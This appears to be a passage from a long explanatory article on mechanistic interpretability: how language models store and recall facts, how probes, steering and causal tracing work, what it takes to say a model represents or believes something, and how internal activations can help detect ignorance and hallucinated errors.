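# Why it matters how language models represent knowledge: transparency, correcting errors and bias, and removing dangerous information

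## How language models hold facts and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". The model learned this fact during training, without a programmer entering it. Training adjusts the model's weights (or parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that define the network, until the model predicts text well. The link between the tower and the city is stored somewhere in those weights.

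Researchers want to know where such a link is located and what form it takes so that they can find and fix errors, see whether a person's sex or race affects how a model treats them, remove information that could help someone build a weapon, and notice when a model's output conflicts with the information it represents internally. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network instead of studying only its inputs and outputs.

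### From tokens to a prediction

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), "The Space Needle" becomes four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

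Most current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors write feed-forward network) processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

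Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

These vectors, called the model's activations, exist only while the model processes a particular text, whereas the weights stay the same from one text to the next. Activations can encode facts from training and facts from the text being processed. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) gives an example of each. A model's representation of "banana" encodes that bananas are fruits, which comes from training, and its representation of "I poured out the bottle" encodes that the bottle is now empty, which comes from the sentence. Altering an activation affects one run of the model, while altering a weight affects every later run.

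Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts, and a researcher can examine these one at a time. The method that needs the least computation is the logit lens. It takes a vector from a middle layer, applies the conversion that the model normally applies at the end, and shows which words score highest. This works only to the extent that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues advise treating the result as an approximation in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

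### Where a fact sits and how the model recalls it

Much of the research starts from the idea that MLP layers work as memories. An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector x by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = σ(x W_in) W_out

Each neuron in the layer has one set of weights in W_in and another in W_out. The first acts as a key, and the neuron becomes active when x matches it. The second acts as a value, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activity. Zhang and colleagues credit this interpretation to a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and co-authors, and report that single neurons often promote clusters of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media".

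*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole second matrix W as the memory, a version of the idea that depends less on single neurons. If K collects the key vectors for many subjects and V collects the vectors that carry their properties, then W approximately satisfies WK ≈ V. On this view, no single neuron has to represent Seattle. Many facts share the same numbers in W, so a careless change to one fact can disturb others.

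*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two models retrieve a stored fact to complete a prompt. The models were GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), each tested on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. A prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" contains a subject and a relation, and the correct completion is the attribute, "Apple". The researchers blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, across a window of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the subject's tokens cut it by up to 60%, and blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%. The relation had its effect in earlier layers than the subject did.

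To find out what happens to the subject before the last token draws on it, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The average of the subject's token vectors before any layer had acted on them scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The layers must therefore add most of these associations. The researchers switched off parts of the layers in turn and found that the early MLP layers were the main source.

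Recall has two stages. Early and middle layers add many attributes to the subject's vector, and later layers extract the one that matches the relation. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, extracted the attribute in about 70% of predictions. These heads often stored subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so MLP layers are not the only store of facts. The experiment covered only correct answers, so it doesn't show what happens when recall fails, which someone hoping to repair errors would want to know.

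### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, while the model's weights stay frozen. The simplest kind is linear, which multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and picks the label with the highest score. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used linear probes to test whether two models, BART and T5, tracked a changing situation. In one task, the text listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. From T5's activations, the probe recovered the full final state of an individual beaker 75.5% of the time, but guessing that nothing had changed was already right 62.7% of the time. For all the beakers at once, the probe was right 14.3% of the time and the guess was never right. In a second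 task, a text-based game with rooms and objects, the probe recovered the whole state 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the guess.

High accuracy shows that a classifier can find the information in the model, but researchers need other evidence to determine whether the model uses it or represents it in any stronger sense.

A direction is a line in activation space along which a concept, such as gender or truth, appears to vary. The usual way to find one needs no classifier. A researcher collects activations at one layer for texts that show the concept and for texts that show its opposite, averages each group, and subtracts:

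v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for the first group and μ₋ the average for the second. Steering means adding a multiple of v to an activation z while the model runs, so that z becomes z + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. The method assumes that the model encodes the concept along a straight line, separately from other concepts. If the true statements in a sample are also longer than the false ones, the difference between the averages will reflect length as well as truth.

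Looking at single neurons tends to disappoint, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It expands an activation vector x into a much longer list of features a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and then rebuilds the original as closely as it can:

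a = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active on any given text. People can then try to name each feature. For instance, a feature that promotes the words "Food" and "food" gets the label "food". The rebuilt vectors are imperfect copies, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate until the reconstruction departs from the original model's behaviour.

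In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation or a weight to see how the output changes. Steering is one kind. Two others are ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average, and patching, which replaces it with a value from a different run. In one ablation that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers switched off neurons that respond selectively to Chinese, and the model answered in English. Li and colleagues tried patching on the beakers. They took a story in which someone drained the first beaker and copied into it the second beaker's vectors from another story, in which someone drained the second beaker instead. If the vectors carry the state of the beaker, the model should now treat both as empty. T5's next instructions fitted that situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered stories. Unlike the probe result, this shows that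 the representation affects what the model writes.

### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng and colleagues used patching to look for the parts of a model that carry a particular fact. Their procedure, which they called causal tracing, uses three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the activations.
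2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token the researcher copies back the saved activations for a few layers (ten neighbouring MLP layers in this example) and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The probability of "Seattle" may partly recover.

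The tracing effect is the size of the recovery:

effect = p(Seattle | noised subject, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noised subject)

To compare this effect across facts, Hase and colleagues divide it by the total drop in probability that the noise caused, here 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. If restoring one block of layers raised the probability to 0.6, the effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of that drop. Repeating the third run for every token and every layer shows where copying information back helps.

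Tracing gives less clear results for most facts than for the Space Needle. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored the MLP and attention parts of a layer separately at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points for MLP and 1.6 for attention, which mattered more at the end of the prompt. This fits the two-stage account reasonably well, though Meng and colleagues place the decisive MLP layers in the middle of the stack and Geva and colleagues put more weight on the lower ones. Neither result establishes where to intervene to change a fact, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not show which layer to edit.

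The pattern may not hold for every family of models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the expected pattern, with the strongest effects in early MLP layers, but in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, attention in the earliest layers contributed more. This finding is not yet firmly established.

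The evidence for the exception is mixed. Cutting those attention layers out of the restored run should have removed most of the effect, but it barely changed. Choe and colleagues attributed this to a weakness in the cutting method. They then used another test, which sets each part's output to zero, and the results again pointed to attention. The DeepSeek model that shows the same pattern is built on Qwen, so it adds little independent support.

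Researchers also disagree more broadly about where models hold knowledge. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) groups the research under two hypotheses. The first is that knowledge sits in particular regions, such as MLP layers or single attention heads, and the second is that it lies in the connections among parts. Deleting a fact would probably be easier if the first is right. If several routes through the network lead to the same answer, blocking one may leave the others open.

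### Why look inside at all

Li and colleagues suggested early on that researchers might expose biases from the training data by probing which properties a model assigns to a person at first mention, and might correct errors by editing representations directly. In their impact statement, they list better factual accuracy and coherence and less bias and toxicity among the hoped-for gains, but warn that the same techniques could make models more effective at producing false or abusive text.

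Two years later, Hernandez and colleagues argued that the need would remain even as models improved, because large training sets contain errors, contradictions and biases, and go out of date. In one of their examples, the model continues a prompt about Anita's law office by describing Anita as a nurse. A user can sometimes fix such an error by rewording the prompt, but finding wording that works takes effort and may be impossible. Their method, REMEDI, instead writes an attribute such as "is a lawyer" into the model's representation of the name.

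Removing hazardous knowledge and catching output that contradicts a model's internals are extensions of the same reasoning. The general argument has four premises:

1. The model represents the relevant knowledge internally.
2. Researchers can read that representation.
3. The reading tells them something that the model's output does not.
4. Acting on the representation changes the model as intended.

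The beaker experiments support the first two premises and, in a very simple world, the fourth. They offer little support for the third, since Li and colleagues left open whether mistakes in a model's output come from mistakes in its representation.

One premise can also hold when another fails. Hernandez and colleagues point out that information may be present in a model's activations without influencing the text that follows. A probe would then succeed, but an edit along the same direction might do nothing. Conversely, fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can change a model's answers without anyone having read a representation first. And asking the model the question in several different ways and comparing the answers is always an easy alternative to relying on the third premise.

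How much each premise matters depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a model for bias could do without the fourth premise, provided that the reading of the model's internals is accurate and shows more than ordinary tests of its output do. Someone removing dangerous knowledge needs a strict version of the fourth, because a change that only keeps the knowledge out of ordinary answers leaves it in the weights, where a determined user could recover it.

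## What it takes to say that a model represents or believes something

The first premise of that argument, that a model represents the relevant knowledge, can mean several things. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an invented case. A language model reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and, to the question of who was unwell, answers "the patient". With "he" in place of "she", it answers "the doctor". A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male, and someone who offers it might be making any of four claims:

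1. A probe can decode the doctor's supposed gender from the model's activations.
2. The model uses that information to choose its answer.
3. The activations represent the doctor's gender, which means that they could also get it wrong.
4. The model believes that the doctor is a man, and this belief would shape its answers to many other questions.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. The claims are easy to confuse, partly because machine-learning researchers often call any activation vector a "representation", whatever it does in the model.

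### Why decoding alone proves little

A good probe does establish the first claim, and information theory explains why. Let Z be the property and h the activation vector. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that h carries about Z is the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy loss, is never smaller than H(Z | h), so

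I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss of the probe

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number. A probe's poor performance is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the activations may carry it in a form that this probe can't read.

But a probe can memorise the right label for each word, because activations carry a great deal of information, including which word the model is processing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorise in this way. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same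 wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training depended on these arbitrary tags, so a probe could learn them only word by word.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real labels, though low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

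Selectivity can also change which layer of a model appears to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such labels, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Researchers still use control tasks, and sometimes design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position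 alone. The controls therefore shuffle labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, which rules out position as the only explanation for their success.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a highly selective probe does not settle the second claim. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested it by erasing a property from a model's activations and measuring how much its word predictions worsened. They used BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations, erased the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. For comparison, the researchers also erased an equal number of random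 directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction, unaltered | Property erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

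Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect phrase boundaries accurately in a model's representations, but erasing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasing a property harmed performance, although six is a small sample for such a test.

The result for phrase boundaries is limited because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from erasing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. So the experiment shows that BERT made little or no use of the boundary information in its final layer,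 even though a probe could easily read it there, but it doesn't show whether BERT needed that information earlier.

Erasing a property thoroughly is also difficult. Erasing the information about where a phrase starts took 18 rounds, so one round would have left some of it readable. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against removing a single direction to test whether a model needs something. Erasing too much is also a risk, since erasing random directions caused a drop to 56.5%.

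### Harding's three conditions for representation

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She gives a test for each criterion and offers the three as building blocks that can be adapted to different theories.

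The information condition requires a successful probe. BERT's activations meet this condition for coarse part of speech, but after the erasure they no longer do, at least for linear probes.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher reduces that information, leaves other properties as they were, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If erasing grammatical number moves both to 50%, the model was using number. If the erasure instead produces "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the output has changed but the choice between singular and plural has not, so the test doesn't show that the model uses number. Coarse part of speech in BERT's final layer probably passes this test, while phrase boundaries fail it when the word being predicted is visible in the input.

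The third condition separates a representation from a mere correlation. A rock's temperature carries information about the weather, but unlike a thermometer, the rock doesn't have the function of showing the temperature, so it can't be wrong about it. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person who puts on prism glasses and reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about the object as it would without the glasses, so the amount of information can't explain the mistake.

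Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If nothing improves, the error came from somewhere else. The beaker experiment in the previous section comes close to a real case, since the patched activations made T5 continue as if a beaker were empty when no one had emptied it in the text.

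These tests are ideals that evidence can meet only to a degree, because no one can check every probe that might stand in for the way later layers read an activation, or hold every other property fixed. Some philosophers also reject the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close equivalents of the first two but argues that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing and doesn't belong in a test for representation. The condition still seems useful for repairing errors, because it distinguishes a model that holds a wrong value from one that holds none.

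### Four standards for belief

A belief is more than a representation of one property, because a believer can take almost any statement to be true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for identifying an internal representation that marks statements as true and that the model uses when producing text. A candidate representation can meet these standards to a greater or lesser degree. The examples below assume the candidate is a direction with a true side and a false side.

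| Standard | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it sorts settled facts correctly | "Paris is the capital of France" falls on the true side and "Penguins can fly" on the false side | Both fall on the true side |
| Coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both read as true |
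| Uniformity: one way of reading it works across subjects | The same direction works for the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers | The two sides swap when the subject changes from cities to numbers |
| Use: the model relies on it as on a belief | Pushing "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same push leaves the advice unchanged |

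No single standard is enough. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where true claims also tend to be easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. A direction that tracked either of those properties instead of truth would score just as well. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers, since the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd whatever the count, but "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent property. In practice, truth probes have failed even on simple negation. One probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not". Herrmann and Levinstein also cite weak evidence against uniformity from work that found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities.

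It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. If a researcher edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". It is less clear how editing a belief should change the output, since true beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that current models meet the four standards. They think that if nothing in a model meets them, talking about its beliefs would not be very useful.

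### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

Some critics think the search for such a mark is a mistake from the start. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote him, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. This reply removes an argument that models lack beliefs, but it isn't evidence that they have any.

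A second reply draws on dispositional and interpretationist theories, which define belief by behavior rather than by internal features. On these theories, to believe something is roughly to behave, or be disposed to behave, as the belief predicts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories of this kind imply that language agents, which are systems that use a language model to pursue goals, have beliefs. Some versions might also imply that thermometers have beliefs, which makes the conclusion less impressive. Most philosophers of mind probably hold that belief requires an internal representation.

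Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the behavioural view into an experiment. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. If a model acts on a belief, one hidden number z between 0 and 1 should account for all of its answers to a case. For a yes/no decision a, the assumed link was

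logit Pr(a = yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β describe how the model responds to that question. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models scored much lower. Letting z have two dimensions gave no detectable improvement.

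This is good evidence that a capable model's answers to such questions are consistent with one another, and that may be all "belief" needs to mean if the goal is to predict what the model will do next. But z comes entirely from the model's answers. If a model gave the same false answer in 16 consistent ways, the method would record the falsehood as its belief. Finding a conflict between what a model believes and what it outputs requires evidence of the belief besides the output.

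### Whether the representation stays stable over a conversation

An internal mark of truth would provide that evidence only if it kept its meaning while the model was in use. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Gemma 3, a Google model, mainly in its 27-billion-parameter version. They gave the model yes/no questions together with each possible answer, and trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers by the activation at the answer. They then put conversations in front of the questions and calculated

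margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

where φ is the classifier's score and the sum runs over the questions q. A negative margin means that the two kinds of answer have, on the whole, changed sides.

A short prompt declaring it "opposite day" turned the margin negative and reduced Gemma's accuracy on general questions from 99.0% to 11.8%. The classifier may therefore have found only a direction for whichever answer the situation called for. The researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find something that stayed the same under that instruction. Then they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, where Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero.

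Lampinen and colleagues prefer to interpret this as the model playing a role rather than changing its belief. When two copies of a language model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories that were plainly science fiction shifted it much less. On this interpretation, the direction tracks what the current character would assert, which is often but not always true. The direction would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, because they count a direction that flips with the subject as a different way of encoding truth.

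The researchers tried only a few conversations. They measured activations after the answer was in place, so they could not show that these activations caused anything. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and small in the 4-billion one, and they could repeat only the opposite-day test on a model from another family. Some other feature of the activations might track truth throughout a conversation. Until someone finds one, it seems unsafe to assume that a truth direction found in single questions will still track truth in a long conversation.

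A model should change its estimate when a user gives it good evidence, so its beliefs should not be completely stable. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how far they should persist over time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a scale. The stability of a statement P that the model believes is the share of statements x, among all those it does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief. If this holds for eight out of ten such statements, the stability of P is 0.8. A similar question arises for facts that researchers implant by editing, because a model may state such a fact when asked directly but abandon it under pressure.

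### What each purpose requires

An auditor can show that a recruitment model has access to applicants' sex by using a selective probe to read sex from the model's activations. To show that sex affects the model's recommendations, the auditor needs evidence that the model uses this information, since sex could be like phrase boundaries in BERT, which are easy to read from the activations but don't affect the output. Tests of the model's decisions can provide this evidence as well as interventions can.

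Tracing a wrong answer to a wrong internal value requires establishing the third claim, and Harding's correction test is the right kind of evidence for it. For an edit to that value to also change the model's answers to related questions and rewordings, the edited fact must also be coherent in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

A developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model has to show that the information is gone. A probe's failure to find it isn't proof, because the probe's loss gives only a lower bound on how much information the activations carry, and another decoder might still recover it.

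Showing that a model lied is the most demanding claim to support. The model must have a belief, produce an output that contradicts it and, on most definitions, intend to mislead. It must hold the belief at that point in the conversation, and the evidence for the belief must not come from the output in question. The direction that Lampinen and colleagues studied would be a poor basis for a lie detector, because the detector would have classed the false answers in the chakra conversation as factual.

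## Inaccuracy: ignorance, false belief and misreport

Suppose that a user asks three language models for the capital of Australia, and all three answer "Sydney". The capital is Canberra, but the mistake has a different cause in each model:

1. Ignorance: one model never learned which city is the capital, and guesses Sydney because it is a large, famous Australian city.
2. False belief: another model represents Sydney as the capital, perhaps because many of its training documents made the same mistake.
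3. Misreport: the last model represents Canberra as the capital but outputs "Sydney".

"Belief" here means only a stable internal answer, which may not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. A misreport can be accidental, as when the model fails to retrieve a fact it stores. A later section covers deliberate false statements.

The user sees the same word in all three cases, so they can't identify the cause from the word alone. Its probability isn't enough either, because a model can assign a high probability to a guess.

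Each cause needs a different remedy. The ignorant model needs the missing fact, from more training data or a search tool, or training to answer "I don't know". The model with the false belief needs its stored belief corrected, which a later section covers. The misreporting model already has the fact, so more documents about Canberra might not help, but rewording the question or having the model reason before it answers might.

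Most experiments separate only two of these causes. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) divide false answers (usually called hallucinations) into those where the model lacks the right answer and those where it has it but gives another. They found that the second kind is common across models and datasets, and report that telling the two apart helps to reduce errors. Their first group includes both ignorance and false belief, since a model that has stored Sydney as Australia's capital also lacks the right answer, Canberra.

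### What repeated answers reveal

An easy next step, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to ask the question many times and let the model sample a fresh answer each time. A common measure of the spread is semantic entropy. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, and if p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

*PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, computes H from ten answers. If four answers are Sydney, three are Melbourne and three are Canberra, H is about 1.09 using natural logarithms. If all ten are Sydney, H is zero.

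In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and sorted the errors by pattern. On some questions, the model gave more than ten different answers. On others, it repeated one wrong answer at least half the time or switched between a right answer and a wrong one. These and a few similar patterns covered 96% of the errors made by one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model.

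Widely varying answers to the same question are good evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. A consistent wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignorant and always guess the most famous city, or it may know the answer and misreport it every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy, a measure of how much answers vary in meaning, as catching only a subset of false answers. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that checks for agreement can fail when a model keeps repeating the same mistake. If looking inside the model helps at all, it should help with these consistent errors.

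### Predicting errors from activations

REMEDI, the 2023 editing method from the first section, was also an early attempt to predict errors before the model writes anything. For each statement, such as "is located in London", it computes a vector d to add to the activation for a name. Hernandez and colleagues also used these vectors for reading. If h is the model's activation for "London Bridge", they predicted an error whenever

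h · d(located in Arizona) > h · d(located in London)

that is, whenever the activation matched a false statement better than the true one.

The vectors worked well for changing GPT-J's output. Given one sentence from a person's biography, GPT-J ranked the correct occupation first out of 28 in 55% of cases. This rose to 71% when Hernandez and colleagues also added the vector for that sentence to the person's name. With no biography in the prompt, the vector raised accuracy from 5% to 66%. The vectors could also override facts from training. When the researchers used a vector to insert a false statement, such as that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis, GPT-J ranked it above the true one 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when they put the statement in the prompt.

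REMEDI was much less successful at predicting errors. Hernandez and colleagues measured this with the φ coefficient, a correlation between predicted and actual errors that is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect prediction. REMEDI scored 0.26 on facts from training and 0.24 on cases where the prompt supplied new information that the model might ignore. (F1, another common measure, was 0.39 and 0.42, but a model with random weights scored even higher.) A classifier trained directly on labelled examples of GPT-J's errors scored 0.93 on both. So the activations carried a strong signal that an error was coming, but REMEDI detected only a small part of it. REMEDI also needs someone to supply the true fact, and anyone who knows it can check the model's answer directly.

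Later detectors mostly learn from labelled errors. Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets. They found that the error signal varied greatly between tokens and was strongest at those of the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing at random scores 0.5. On trivia questions, the probe reached 0.85 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. The best alternatives, which used only the model's output probabilities or its own verdict on its answer, reached 0.75 and 0.79 respectively. On a pronoun test and on arithmetic, the probe scored between 0.92 and 0.95 and sometimes led by far more.

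The probes transferred poorly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, it usually beat chance but rarely beat the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This fits the doubts in the previous section about whether there is a single direction for truth. It is also a practical problem, because users will ask kinds of questions that a detector wasn't trained on.

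### Detecting ignorance

Of the three causes, ignorance has the clearest internal mark. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other:

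separation = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

To find features that mark unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They scored each feature on the type of entity where it did worst and kept the features with the highest scores, which ruled out any that worked only for films, for example. One of the resulting features is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

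These features affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues gave the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost all of them, while changing the weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss.

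The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Increasing the "unknown" feature reduced the attention that later heads gave to the entity's name. In the two-stage account of recall, these heads extract facts about the entity. The interventions were strong, at about twice the activation's usual size, and had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

A model can recognise an entity without knowing a particular fact about it. All three models in the Sydney example would presumably recognise Australia, so this feature would fail to flag even the ignorant one. Ferrando and colleagues chose another feature because its activity differed between right and wrong answers. That feature is more suitable for a detector, and it reached an AUC of 0.73 on questions the model attempted.

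Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector for long answers, which mix true and false details. They had a second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search the web and label the names, dates and citations in thousands of answers as supported or not. They then trained a linear probe to estimate, from each token's activation near the end of the network, how likely the token was to belong to an unsupported item. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe can flag an invented court case as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation.

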